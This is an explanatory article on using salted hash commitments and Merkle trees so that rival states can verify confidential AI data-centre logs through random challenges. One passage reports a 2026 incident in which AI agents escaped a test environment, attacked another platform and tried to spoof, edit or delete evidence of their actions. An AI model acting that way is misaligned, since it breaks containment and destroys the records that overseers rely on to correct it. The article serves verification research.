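# Hash commitments with challenge-based opening for confidential AI activity logs

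## What the logs contain and why they are committed before they are shown

A hash commitment is a short string of characters that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Whoever holds the data computes the string with a public formula and hands it over. If the data are revealed later, anyone can rerun the formula and check whether the result matches. Several recent proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) apply this old technique to the activity logs of data centres. The operator would commit to every record of what its AI systems and chips did, keep the records secret, and reveal individual records only when an outside party asked for them.

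### The two parties

Suppose two rival states agree to restrict automated AI research, meaning the use of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) to write, run and improve the code behind the next generation of AI. No such agreement exists, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which the governments of the United States and China check each other's compliance with a broadly similar bilateral deal.

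The prover is the party that runs the data centre and wants to show that it complies, and the verifier is the party that checks. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that each state may play both roles at once. One direction is enough to explain the mechanism, so here state A proves and state B verifies.

The prover and the verifier do not trust each other. Cankaya assumes the worst of both in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. His prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies to break the rules without being detected. His verifier is a second such bloc, willing to use the inspections to steal trained models, code and data.

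State B can learn only a limited amount about a data centre's work from outside. Satellite images reveal the centre's rough scale, and other sources may reveal its hardware, but Harack and colleagues point out that general-purpose chips can run almost any computation. Cankaya expects that aggregate figures, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, carry too little information to expose covert violations. He considers a permitted model doing forbidden work the hardest case to detect. Automated AI research can be such a case, because a coding agent that repairs billing software and one that redesigns a training algorithm may be the same model on the same chips. The log has to include the content of the work because nothing else distinguishes the two.

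### What a log entry holds

Each log entry is one record, and two types matter here. An agent record covers one action by an agent, and a job record covers one block of computing. The examples below are invented.

| Record | Field | Example | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Prompt | "Find out why the new optimiser fails after 40,000 steps" | The research question, and that a new optimiser exists |
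| Agent | Tool call | Run a training script on a named data set | Data sources and internal tools |
| Agent | Code change | Eleven altered lines in a training schedule | The method itself |
| Agent | Result | Test error fell by 3% | Whether the idea works |
| Job | Start time | 2 March, 04:10 | The rhythm of development, or a surge before a military operation |
| Job | Chip count | 512 | Capacity |
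| Job | Duration | 36 hours | With the chip count, the size of the run |
| Job | Project | Sonar classification | The existence of a defence programme |

A competing company would pay for the code change and the result. A defence ministry would most want to hide the project field, though times and chip counts can reveal a good deal on their own. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that states worry that others will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and that companies worry about losing the insights on which their lead depends. If a state has been bluffing about its strength, even a harmless-looking inventory would hurt it.

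Removing the sensitive fields would not solve the problem, because the verifier needs many of them. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities, lets the verifier confirm that the registry is correct, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. Calculating chip-hours requires each job's chip count and duration. The job in the table, for example, used 512 chips for 36 hours, or 18,432 chip-hours.

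Suppose State A's data centre produces 1,000,000 log entries a month. Of these, 1,000 are violating entries, which record research that the agreement forbids. Another 2,000 are sensitive entries, which record lawful activity but would harm A if B read them. The other 997,000 are neither violating nor sensitive.

Some proposals start from a less orderly record. In Cankaya's design, devices on the network cables hash the raw traffic without identifying where one file ends and the next begins, and the prover supplies a manifest that maps stretches of traffic to particular requests and answers. The source of the record affects how far B can believe it, but the commitment works the same way with either kind of record.

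### Why neither full disclosure nor secrecy works

If State A handed over the whole log, B would have evidence of all 1,000 violations, but also all 2,000 secrets. A could not rely on a promise from B to forget the secrets, since B could copy them before anyone noticed. The openness a state needs to show compliance also makes it less secure, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. They regard it as the central political difficulty for some of the agreements they study.

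Alternatively, A could keep the log private and produce entries on request. Suppose B's intelligence service hears in June that A's agents spent March redesigning a training algorithm, and B demands the March records. A has had three months to falsify them and now knows what B suspects, so it can give B records that omit the redesign. B has nothing to compare them with. This also hurts A if it is honest, because B has no more reason to believe true records than false ones.

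A commitment closes that gap. If A had sent B a fingerprint of each day's records throughout March, before knowing what B would ask, then in June A would have to produce records that match those fingerprints or admit that it cannot.

A 2005 US National Academies study of how states could monitor nuclear stockpiles made a related case for early commitment. Its chapter *Nuclear Weapons* describes a circular problem in which states would exchange detailed inventories only after years of growing trust, but that trust would depend on earlier exchanges. In the meantime, the chance to record the assembly and dismantling of weapons would pass. A state can, however, deliver a committed declaration long before it is willing to let anyone read it. When it does so, it must either tell the truth or commit to a falsehood that a later inspection may expose.

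Cankaya adds a reason specific to software. As long as the records and their commitments survive, the verifier can re-examine them with better analysis tools, so a cheating prover has to fool future tools as well as current ones. This requires the prover to store the records, or the means to reproduce them exactly, for as long as the verifier may ask for them.

### Hash, commitment, binding and hiding

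A hash is a short fingerprint of fixed length that a public formula computes from data of any length. The formula SHA-256, a US government standard, always gives 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Take a log entry cut down to one field, the chip count, and let its whole content be the single character 1. Its SHA-256 hash is:

`6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b`

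If the job used two chips, so that the entry reads 2, the hash is:

`d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35`

The two entries differ by one digit, but their hashes have no visible relation to each other. Any laptop can reproduce both lines in a fraction of a second. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an entry from its hash other than guessing entries and hashing each guess.

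A commitment is a published value that fixes data without revealing it, and a hash can serve as one. The usual comparison is to a bid in a sealed envelope, which the bidder submits by a deadline and the auctioneer opens later. The National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons* uses this comparison but adds that a commitment can be opened only with the cooperation of the prover, the party that made it. The prover can always refuse or say that it has lost the file, so an agreement has to treat a missing record as a failure, as Cankaya's draft does.

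A commitment is binding if the prover cannot change the data after publishing the commitment. For a hash, this means nobody can feasibly find two different entries with the same fingerprint. If A could find such a pair, it could commit to an incriminating entry and later open a harmless one instead. For SHA-256, the standard search for one takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer can make.

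That assurance depends on the hash formula and may not last. The 2005 study used SHA-1 as its example of a secure hash, but in 2017 researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An agreement meant to last for decades has to allow for the possibility that a formula will be broken. Harack and colleagues suggest committing with several hash formulas in parallel, so that a forger would need two different files whose hashes match under every formula.

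A commitment is hiding if the verifier cannot read the data from it. A bare hash hides only contents that nobody could guess, though some popular accounts claim more. *If you can't trust, then verify* (2026), a plain-language retelling of Cankaya's proposal, says that a fingerprint reveals nothing about a file's contents. But B could find the chip count above by hashing every number from 1 to 100,000 and looking for a match. The usual remedy is a salt, a secret random number that the prover adds to each entry before hashing it.

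### The protocol in five steps

1. Record. State A's systems write a log entry for every agent action and every computing job.
2. Commit. A hashes the entries and publishes a commitment to them, in practice one value for a large batch, which a tree of hashes called a Merkle tree makes possible. The entries stay in A's own storage.
3. Challenge. B names one entry, or a set of entries, and demands to have them opened.
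4. Open. A discloses those entries and whatever else B needs to recompute the commitment.
5. Check. B hashes what it has received and compares the result with the value from step 2. If the two match, B examines the entry and judges whether the agreement allowed the work.

Suppose A committed in March to the one-field entry that reads 2, but by June wishes it had used only one chip. If A opens an entry that reads 1, B's computer calculates a hash that begins 6b86b273, while the published hash begins d4735e3a. B can tell that the entry has changed by comparing the two hashes, without judgement or inside knowledge.

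Steps 1 and 2 run continuously and cover everything, while the last three steps touch only a small part of the log. Cankaya summarizes the principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". Harack and colleagues similarly point out that a prover can support claims about a large set of data by revealing a very small fraction of it, chosen by the verifier. The inference holds only if A cannot predict the choice, because then any violating entry might be inspected and A cannot arrange for the verifier to see only clean ones.

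An entry can pass one part of the check in step 5 and fail the other. A match proves that A committed to this entry in March, but not that the entry was true. If A's staff labelled a job that trained a forbidden model as "billing software", the false entry will always match its hash, and B will need other evidence to catch it. In most AI proposals, B's officials never see the opened entry. It goes into an auditing environment, a sealed computing facility that releases only an agreed verdict.

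### From timestamps to AI treaties

*How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes how to prove that a document existed by a certain date without showing it to the timestamping service or having to trust the service. In its linked scheme, the client submits only a hash, and the service ties each new timestamp to the one before it, so nobody can insert a back-dated document without breaking the links that follow. According to *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and prints the current hash in the New York Times, so a forger would have to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper.

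The National Academies proposed using commitments for arms control in *Nuclear Weapons*. A state would write one record per weapon, with its serial number, type, date of assembly, status and location, and add a field of random characters to keep the other side from guessing the contents. It would then hand over a hash of each record. The other side would pick a hash, ask for the matching record, recompute the hash and visit the site to check that the weapon was there. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten later developed the idea into a cryptographic escrow for nuclear declarations.

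Political progress lagged far behind the mathematics. In 1995, Russia declined even to discuss an American draft on confidential stockpile exchanges, and it showed no interest in another proposal in 2000.

A warhead is also easier to inspect than a computing job, because a finished computation leaves no physical object to look at. Cankaya's substitute for a site visit is to rerun the declared job inside the auditing environment and check whether it produces the same output.

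Work on AI agreements began to give commitments serious attention in 2025 and 2026. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues listed them among the building blocks of verification, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six largely independent layers of checking, from whistleblower programmes to chips that log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) has the verifier, rather than the prover, capture, hash and timestamp all traffic into and out of the data centre. The prover must then show on request that its declared work accounts for the traffic. Cankaya's draft combines this kind of traffic tap with random challenges and a sealed place to examine the results, and is intended to use parts already on the market.

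As of early December 2026, no treaty uses commitments and challenges for AI logs, and the equipment for one is not ready. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reported in August that a small group of engineers was still working on the technology. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the hardware layers until research had progressed substantially. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data centre computing were unverifiable in 2025 but could become verifiable after five years of serious effort. Harack describes a trial of a related technique, in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on private data from more than one organisation. He doubts, though, that the commercial hardware used in such trials would withstand a determined attack by a great power.

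Because verification tools are lacking, an agreement to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert. Working verification would allow the data centres to run again while the agreement stayed in force.

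## From log entry to published root

State A has to turn a month of log entries into one short value that it can publish. It writes each entry in a fixed format, hashes the entries, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the security certificates of websites, works the same way. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162), an internet specification, gives the formulas that A needs.

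Anyone can read the entries in those logs, but A wants to keep its entries secret. The IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body, comes closer to A's situation. It describes logs that help people look up each other's encryption keys but store commitments to the keys rather than the keys themselves.

### One exact format for every entry

A's hash will match the published one only if every byte of the entry is the same. Suppose A's scheduler stores a job as `{"chips":512,"hours":36}`, and an archive later exports it as `{"hours":36.0,"chips":512}`. Both entries describe the same job, but their hashes differ, and B cannot tell a change of format from an edit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) therefore treats such format changes as a security problem.

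The solution is a canonical form, a single permitted way to write each record. For records in JSON, the text format in the example, a published standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, fixes the order of the fields and how numbers are written. Brömme adds that other kinds of evidence need equivalent rules for timestamps, character encoding, redactions and attachments. Implementing these rules can take up much of the engineering work. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,500 lines of code to hash and sign AI models, and much of it puts the files into a fixed order and form.

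An entry about a large file, such as a saved model, can hold the file's hash instead of the file. Meiklejohn and colleagues needed 800 seconds to hash a one-terabyte file on a server with 128 virtual processors, compared with 4,151 seconds to save the file. Disk speed was the main limit.

A then adds a sequence number and a salt of 32 random bytes to each entry. The sequence numbers run from 1 without gaps, and each must match the entry's place in the tree. In a data centre where thousands of processes report at once, messages may arrive out of order, so Brömme recommends a single gateway that assigns the numbers.

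### Hashing upward to the root

The tree needs two formulas, in which ‖ means "followed by":

```
leaf(i) = HASH(0x00 ‖ salt(i) ‖ i ‖ entry(i))
node    = HASH(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)
```

HASH is SHA-256, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes. Laurie and colleagues hash only the prefix and the entry, because a public log doesn't need a salt. Here the salt and sequence number have fixed lengths, so nobody can dispute where they end and the entry begins.

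A applies the first formula to every entry to get the leaves, which form the bottom row of the tree. It then applies the second formula to each pair of neighbouring leaves, and to each pair of the results, until it reaches the root. If the number of entries is not a power of two, some branches are shorter than others, but the tree's shape still depends only on the number of entries.

SHA-256 is tedious to calculate by hand, so the following tree uses a toy hash. The leaf hash of a number x is the last three digits of 7x. The node hash of a left value a and a right value b is the last three digits of 3a + 7b + 1. The four entries are chip counts, without salts or sequence numbers.

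```
                 659   (root)
               /     \
            889       713
           /   \     /   \
         584   448 056   792   (leaves)
          |     |   |     |
         512    64  8    256   (entries)
```

For example, 7 × 512 = 3,584, so the first leaf is 584. For the node above the first two leaves, 3 × 584 + 7 × 448 + 1 = 4,889, so the node is 889. A publishes only the root, 659.

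Suppose B now challenges the third entry. A opens it by sending the number 8 and an inclusion proof, which is the two hashes B cannot calculate itself (792 and 889). B calculates the leaf, 56, combines it with 792 to get 713, and combines 889 with 713 to get 659, which matches the published root. If A had claimed that the job used 9 chips, B would have got 806 instead.

Unlike SHA-256, the toy hash is not binding. A job with 1,512 chips has the same leaf, 584, as the job with 512, so A could swap one for the other.

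### One million entries

Each extra level doubles the number of entries a tree can hold. Nineteen levels hold up to 524,288 entries and 20 hold up to 1,048,576, so A's 1,000,000 entries need 20 levels. An inclusion proof contains one hash per level, so most proofs contain 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. The last 16,960 entries sit on shorter branches, and their proofs contain only 12 to 19 hashes. A computes just under two million hashes to build the tree, which takes a laptop a few seconds.

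Without a tree, A could publish every leaf separately, but it would have to send B 32 megabytes a month. It could instead hash the whole log as a single file and publish only 32 bytes, but then B could not check one entry without seeing all the others.

An inclusion proof also reveals the entry's position, the approximate size of the tree and the hash of a neighbouring entry. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a stricter structure, a zero-knowledge set, for developers who want to commit to their training data. Its proofs leak only a defined amount of information, and they can also show that an item is absent. A gains less from a zero-knowledge set, because B itself chooses the position and the salt protects the neighbouring entry.

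### Why leaves and nodes have different prefixes

Without the prefixes, A could cheat without breaking SHA-256. Suppose a leaf were the hash of an entry, and a node the hash of two 32-byte values joined together. A could write two records of the same job, one truthful and one harmless, and hash each. It could then join the two hashes into a 64-byte string and log that string as an entry, perhaps described as binary data.

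The hash of this entry is also the hash of a node with the two records beneath it. When B issues a challenge, A can open the binary data, or it can open either record by adding one hash to the proof. A can therefore choose the entry's contents after hearing the challenge, which a commitment should prevent. A could nest this trick ten levels deep to prepare 1,024 alternative records for one place in the log.

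The prefixes prevent this because the input to a leaf hash always begins with 0x00 and the input to a node hash with 0x01. A could make the two results equal only by finding a collision, two different inputs with the same hash. Laurie and colleagues require the prefixes for this reason. Their procedure for checking a proof also checks the proof's length against the number of entries, so a 21-hash proof for a tree of 20 levels would fail.

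### Signing and dating the root

A combines the root with the number of entries and the current time, signs the result, and sends it to B. Laurie and colleagues call this signed message a signed tree head. The signature lets B show other governments that the root came from A. Parties can also compare the roots they received to see whether A sent them different ones.

B knows when it received the root, but a third state may not trust B's word. A timestamping service or a public blockchain can supply an independent date. Brömme points out that this date proves only that the entries existed by then. A could have written them at any earlier time.

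### Showing that the log only grows

If A keeps one tree for the whole month and publishes a new root every day, B needs to know that Tuesday's tree still contains Monday's entries, unaltered and in the same order. A can show this with a consistency proof, a short list of hashes that connects the old root to the new one.

Take a log that grows from four entries to seven. The old root covers the first four entries, and in the new tree it becomes the left half:

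```
new root = HASH(0x01 ‖ old root ‖ hash of the three new entries)
```

B already holds the old root. A sends the hash that covers the three new entries, and B applies the formula and compares the result with the new root. If A had altered any of the first four entries, the left half of the new tree would differ from the old root, and A could not find a right-half hash that made B's result match the new root.

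The proof is slightly longer when the old tree does not exactly fill one side of the new one. For instance, a proof of growth from three entries to seven takes four hashes. Laurie and colleagues put the upper limit at log₂ n, rounded up, plus one, where n is the number of entries in the new tree. For 1,000,000 entries, the limit is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. None of the hashes reveals what A added.

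A hash chain, like the one Haber and Stornetta used for timestamps, is a simpler way to make a log that only grows. Each link is the hash of the previous link joined to the hash of the new entry, so A needs to keep only the latest link to add another. To check a single entry, however, B has to recalculate every link from that entry to the end. For an entry in the middle of A's log, B would need about 500,000 hashes, or 16 megabytes, instead of 640 bytes.

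### How often to publish

Until A publishes a root, A can rewrite the entries under that root and rebuild the tree in seconds. The interval between roots is therefore how long A has to edit entries.

| A publishes a root every | Roots in a 30-day month | Average new entries per root |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Day | 30 | 33,333 |
| Hour | 720 | 1,389 |
| Minute | 43,200 | 23 |

If A committed its log monthly and B learned of a suspicious project in mid-March, A could still delete the whole project from the log. With hourly roots, A would have to decide what to falsify within an hour of the work, usually before it knew what B suspected.

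Publishing signed tree heads at short intervals helps B but reveals more about A's activity. Each tree head includes the number of entries, so B can subtract each count from the next and plot A's activity hour by hour. If the rate jumped from 1,400 entries an hour to 5,000 on the night of 2 March, B would know that something had happened without opening any entries. A cannot omit the count, because B needs it to check proofs and to know which entries it may challenge.

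The timing of publication can also leak information if A publishes whenever it has enough entries. A fixed timetable avoids this. Certificate Transparency uses a version of one, in which log operators must cover each new entry with a signed root within a set delay and must sign the unchanged root again if no entries have arrived.

To hide the counts, A can add dummy entries that contain only a label and a salt. The salts make all leaves look random, so B cannot tell a dummy from a real entry until A opens it. Suppose A's busiest hour produces 5,000 entries and A fills every hour up to that number. Every hour then looks the same, and the month's log grows to 3,600,000 entries, of which 2,600,000 are dummies.

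The extra hashing takes almost no compute, and an inclusion proof grows only from 640 to 704 bytes. The extra work falls mainly on B. If B picks entries at random, 72% of its challenges land on dummies, so it needs 3.6 times as many challenges for the same chance of finding a violating entry. A could use fewer dummies by rounding each day's total up to the next 10,000. At an even pace, a day's 33,333 entries would become 40,000, and B would need only 1.2 times as many challenges. But B would then see when a day's total crossed into the next band.

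Padding also hides less as B opens more entries. If B opened 100 entries from one hour and found 72 dummies, it could estimate that the hour contained about 1,400 real ones. If A's work exceeded 5,000 entries in an hour, A would have to reveal the surge or hold some entries back until the next root, which would give it more time to edit them.

### Recent logs for AI agents

Researchers have begun to design logs of this kind for AI agents, though for companies and private users rather than rival states. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program for personal computers that checks the actions agents submit and records the accepted ones in a Merkle tree. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) puts a proxy between agents and their tools. The proxy compares each tool call with a signed authorisation, adds its decision to a hash chain, and periodically builds a Merkle tree and has an outside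 service timestamp the root. The proxy can also replace sensitive details of a call with hash commitments. Brömme's "black box" records the hashes of selected events on a blockchain, batching routine events and recording risky ones immediately.

Brömme's design responds to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts. An honest operator therefore also needs to keep its log out of the logged agents' reach.

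Of the three, only PunkGo comes with measurements. In Zhang's tests on a desktop computer with new, nearly empty logs, it took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds to process and record an action, and it handled about 400 actions a second. That looks ample for State A, whose million entries a month average only 0.4 a second. However, PunkGo slows down as a log grows because it loads every stored hash before it builds a proof. A proof took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries, and Zhang found a test with 100,000 impractical. At the same rate, a proof from A's log would take about two seconds. Zhang suggests loading only the hashes that the proof needs.

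Racioppi plans measurements but has no results yet. The target is to keep the delay for 95% of automatically approved calls to no more than 5% of the median tool runtime. Another planned test would check a log of 1,000,000 records, the same size as A's. Brömme gives no performance figures.

PunkGo's biggest gap for an international agreement is that it depends on the computer's owner being honest. Zhang showed that PunkGo detects an edit to a stored event, because the edited event no longer matches the original root. But an owner with full control of the machine could stop the program, change the records and build a new tree, a case Zhang excludes. In an agreement between states, the owner is A, the party B distrusts. B could detect the change only if it already held the original root, and PunkGo does not yet publish its roots outside the owner's machine.

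The other two designs do send commitments outside, so the operator can cheat only before sending them. Racioppi acknowledges that the operator could suppress records before then, and suggests shortening the intervals or having a second party sign too.

The designs also differ in what they leave out. PunkGo does not log the actions it rejects, while Mandato logs both refusals and approvals. Mandato should capture every tool call, because the tools accept connections only from the proxy, but a computing job that calls no tools would leave no record. Brömme lets the operator select the important events to log, which may suit a company's internal audit but would allow A to leave out its violations.

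None of the three can prove that an entry is true. PunkGo records what an agent reports about its own work, and Brömme warns that a compromised logging system could suppress a real message and commit to a harmless substitute.

### The condition of the hash functions

A's log stays binding only while nobody can find collisions in SHA-256. The function mixes its input in 64 steps, and researchers measure its strength by attacking versions with fewer steps. They made unusual progress in 2026. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) raised the record for practical collisions from 31 steps to 35. In June, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) reduced a 36-step attack to about 2^58 operations, which the team considers practical, and described a 38-step attack that would take about 2^104. The method did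 not work on 39 steps of SHA-256, but it did work on 39 steps of SHA-512, a longer relative, where the attack would take 2^178 operations.

The full function has 26 more steps than the best of these attacks can handle. Alamgir, Nejati and Bright (2024), in *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT*, attribute the trust in SHA-256 to more than twenty years of intense scrutiny. The US standards institute NIST still approves it. SHA-3, a newer US standard, has a different internal design, and nobody has published a collision for its full version either. That makes it a good candidate for the second formula in the parallel commitments that Harack and colleagues suggest.

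AI systems now find weaknesses in cryptography, but so far not in full hash functions. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, notes that the AES attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds and does not threaten the full version. He thinks the model's failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result.

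In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic problems. Hash functions can be written as such problems, but the model's algorithm does not threaten them in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm just tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

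### The condition of the signatures

Attacks on signatures have advanced more this year than attacks on hashes. An RSA signature depends on a large public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can sign as the owner. In September 2026, people working with AI coding agents factored RSA numbers of 862 and then 896 bits, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the 896-bit record, said that many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips could now break 1024-bit keys.

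If A signed its roots with a 1024-bit RSA key, someone else could forge a root in A's name. A could also disown a genuine root by calling it a forgery. The hashes would be unaffected, because SHA-256 has no secret primes to find. Any independently dated root that B had already received would still bind A to the same entries. A 2048-bit RSA key remains far beyond the September records, but a large quantum computer could break that too.

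Most replacements designed to resist quantum computers, such as the signature standard ML-DSA, depend on mathematical structures called lattices. In November, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible, at least for extremely large inputs. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that an attack on even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) likewise sees no need for immediate action, but wants cryptographers to reassess the strength of the standard keys. CIRG expects the attack to improve and recommends using the highest security level each application can support,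 combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems whose parts can be replaced quickly.

A could also sign with a scheme built only from hashes. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, argues that hash-based cryptography contains fewer patterns for an AI to exploit than lattices do, though he heads a company built on such methods. The standard hash-based scheme, SLH-DSA, is slow and produces signatures of roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes. Trail of Bits' *We wrote the code, and the code won* (2024) therefore recommends it for infrequent messages and long-lived keys. Log roots fit that description, since even hourly signatures of the largest size would total only 36 megabytes a month.

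## How hidden entries could be guessed, and how salts prevent it

State B cannot reverse SHA-256, but it can list every entry A might plausibly have written, hash each one, and look for a match. This method, called a dictionary attack, works on any low-entropy entry, meaning one with so few plausible contents that a computer can try them all.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose each of A's job records holds one of 8 job types, one of 64 chip counts, one of the 720 starting hours in a 30-day month, and one of 1,000 project codes. The number of possible records is:

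```
8 × 64 × 720 × 1,000 = 368,640,000
```

Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports hash rates that the security firm Specops measured on current chips. An RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming, computed 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second. At that rate, B could try all 369 million records in 0.013 seconds. Nvidia's H200, a far more expensive AI chip, computed 15.1 billion a second and would need 0.024 seconds. These rates apply to short inputs. Records of several hundred bytes might take ten times as long to hash, but B could still try them all in well under a second.

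B also needs to try only one way of writing each guess, because the canonical form fixes the order of fields and the format of numbers.

Hourly roots make the search even easier. If A logs each job when it starts, B can learn the starting hour from the first root that covers the record, which leaves only 512,000 candidates. Each leaf contains its own sequence number, so B has to repeat the search for each leaf instead of using one lookup table for all of them. If all 1,000,000 entries were job records of this kind and B had their unsalted leaf hashes, one card could still recover the whole month's records in about 18 seconds.

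Agent records are usually harder to guess, because B has to get every byte right. If a record includes eleven lines of altered code, B must guess those lines exactly to confirm anything else in the record. But agents also log many routine actions that are easier to guess, such as running a standard test and receiving the word "passed". Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, a proposal for publishing AI tests without revealing the answers, warns that an attacker can use a language model to rank the guesses and try the most likely first. A is therefore less safe than the number of possible entries suggests whenever some entries are much more probable than others.

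### Which hashes B can get

If A published every unsalted leaf hash, B could test guesses about each entry separately. A publishes only the root, which depends on every entry, so B would have to guess all the entries at once to check them against it. For 1,000,000 job records, the number of combinations has more than 8 million digits, so a root over many unknown entries hides them even without salts.

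That protection weakens when a root covers few new entries. If the log grows by a single entry between two roots, the consistency proof that connects them includes the new entry's leaf hash. With a root every minute and an average of 23 entries per root, this could easily happen on a quiet night.

Openings also give B leaf hashes, because nearly every inclusion proof starts with the leaf hash of the neighbouring entry. In the toy tree of chip counts, when A opened the third entry, it sent 792, the leaf hash of the fourth. B could have multiplied possible chip counts by 7 until a result ended in 792, and found that the fourth job used 256 chips.

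In A's real log, B could read entry 7 by challenging entry 8. B could also work out the two entries covered by the next hash in the proof. If B knows the hour, there are about 2.6 × 10^11 possible pairs of job records, and one card could test them all in 10 to 20 seconds. The hash after that covers four entries, and testing every possibility would take the card more than 75,000 years. Without salts, B could therefore get four job records for every one that A agreed to open.

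### Where guessing has worked

In 2014, New York City's taxi commission answered a freedom of information request with records of more than 173 million trips. It had tried to hide the identities of taxis and drivers by replacing their numbers with hashes made by MD5, an older hash function. Pandurangan, a former Google engineer, looked into a driver who seemed to be doing an impossible amount of business and recognised the driver's code as the hash of the single character 0. The 0 was a data error, but the match showed how the commission had made the codes.

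Only about 3 million licence numbers and 19 million taxi numbers were possible. Pandurangan hashed all 22 million in under two minutes and decoded the entire data set within an hour, using about ten computers. With public lists that matched licence numbers to names, anyone could then have calculated a driver's income or inferred where the driver lived. The RTX 5090 computes 219.5 billion MD5 hashes a second, so it could hash the same 22 million numbers in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

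Hashing does not protect phone numbers either. Some messaging apps find out which of a user's contacts have accounts by uploading hashes of the numbers in the address book. A single consumer graphics card running the password-cracking program John the Ripper can try every mobile phone number in the world in less than 150 seconds. The apps cannot give each number a secret random salt, because the server has to match the same number from different phones. A can salt each log entry this way because B never has to match one hidden entry with another.

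The closest parallel to A's inclusion proofs comes from DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's system for looking up domain names. When someone asks for a name that does not exist, the server has to prove that it is missing, which it does with a signed statement that there is nothing between two existing names in the list. This revealed the two existing names, so a later version called NSEC3 replaced them with hashes. But *NSEC5* (Goldberg, Naor and colleagues, 2014) describes how an attacker can collect the hashes with a small number of queries and then guess the names offline.

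Their replacement, NSEC5, uses a verifiable random function, which works like a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. An outsider therefore cannot test guesses alone. The paper *NSEC5* proves that a DNSSEC server cannot both prevent tampering and keep its list of names private unless it performs public-key cryptography while answering queries. Huque, Včelák and colleagues (2017) built an updated version and presented it in a talk also called *NSEC5*, but it was not widely adopted. Herzberg (2022), in *Question re prevention of enumeration with DNSSEC (NSEC3, etc.)*, a message to network operators, noted that the draft standard had expired and that the proposal appeared dead.

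A can use a simpler remedy than a domain name server can, because the server has to answer queries about any name, including names it has never stored. B challenges entries by their position in the log, and A has already hashed something at every position, so A can prepare a separate secret for each entry in advance.

### What a secret salt changes

That secret is the salt, which A keeps to itself until it opens the entry. B therefore has to guess the salt as well as the contents. The table below gives the time one RTX 5090 would need to try every possibility.

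| Salt length | To confirm one suspected record | To try all 369 million records |
|---|---|---|
| None | Less than a billionth of a second | 0.013 seconds |
| 32 bits | 0.16 seconds | 1.8 years |
| 64 bits | 21 years | 7.8 billion years |
| 128 bits | 3.9 × 10^20 years | 1.4 × 10^29 years |

The middle column matters more for choosing a length. B may already have a good idea of what a record contains, perhaps from a spy, and want only to confirm it. The salt then has to provide all the protection. A 64-bit salt would be too short, because specialised Bitcoin mining chips compute about 200 trillion hashes a second. If B had a chip that could test salts at that rate, B could try every possible salt in 26 hours.

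No existing computer could complete the search if the salt has 128 bits. A's salts have 256 bits, to protect against better attacks in future. In principle, a large quantum computer could find a 128-bit salt in about 2^64 steps using Grover's algorithm, a quantum method for searching unordered lists. Finding a 256-bit salt this way would take about 2^128 steps.

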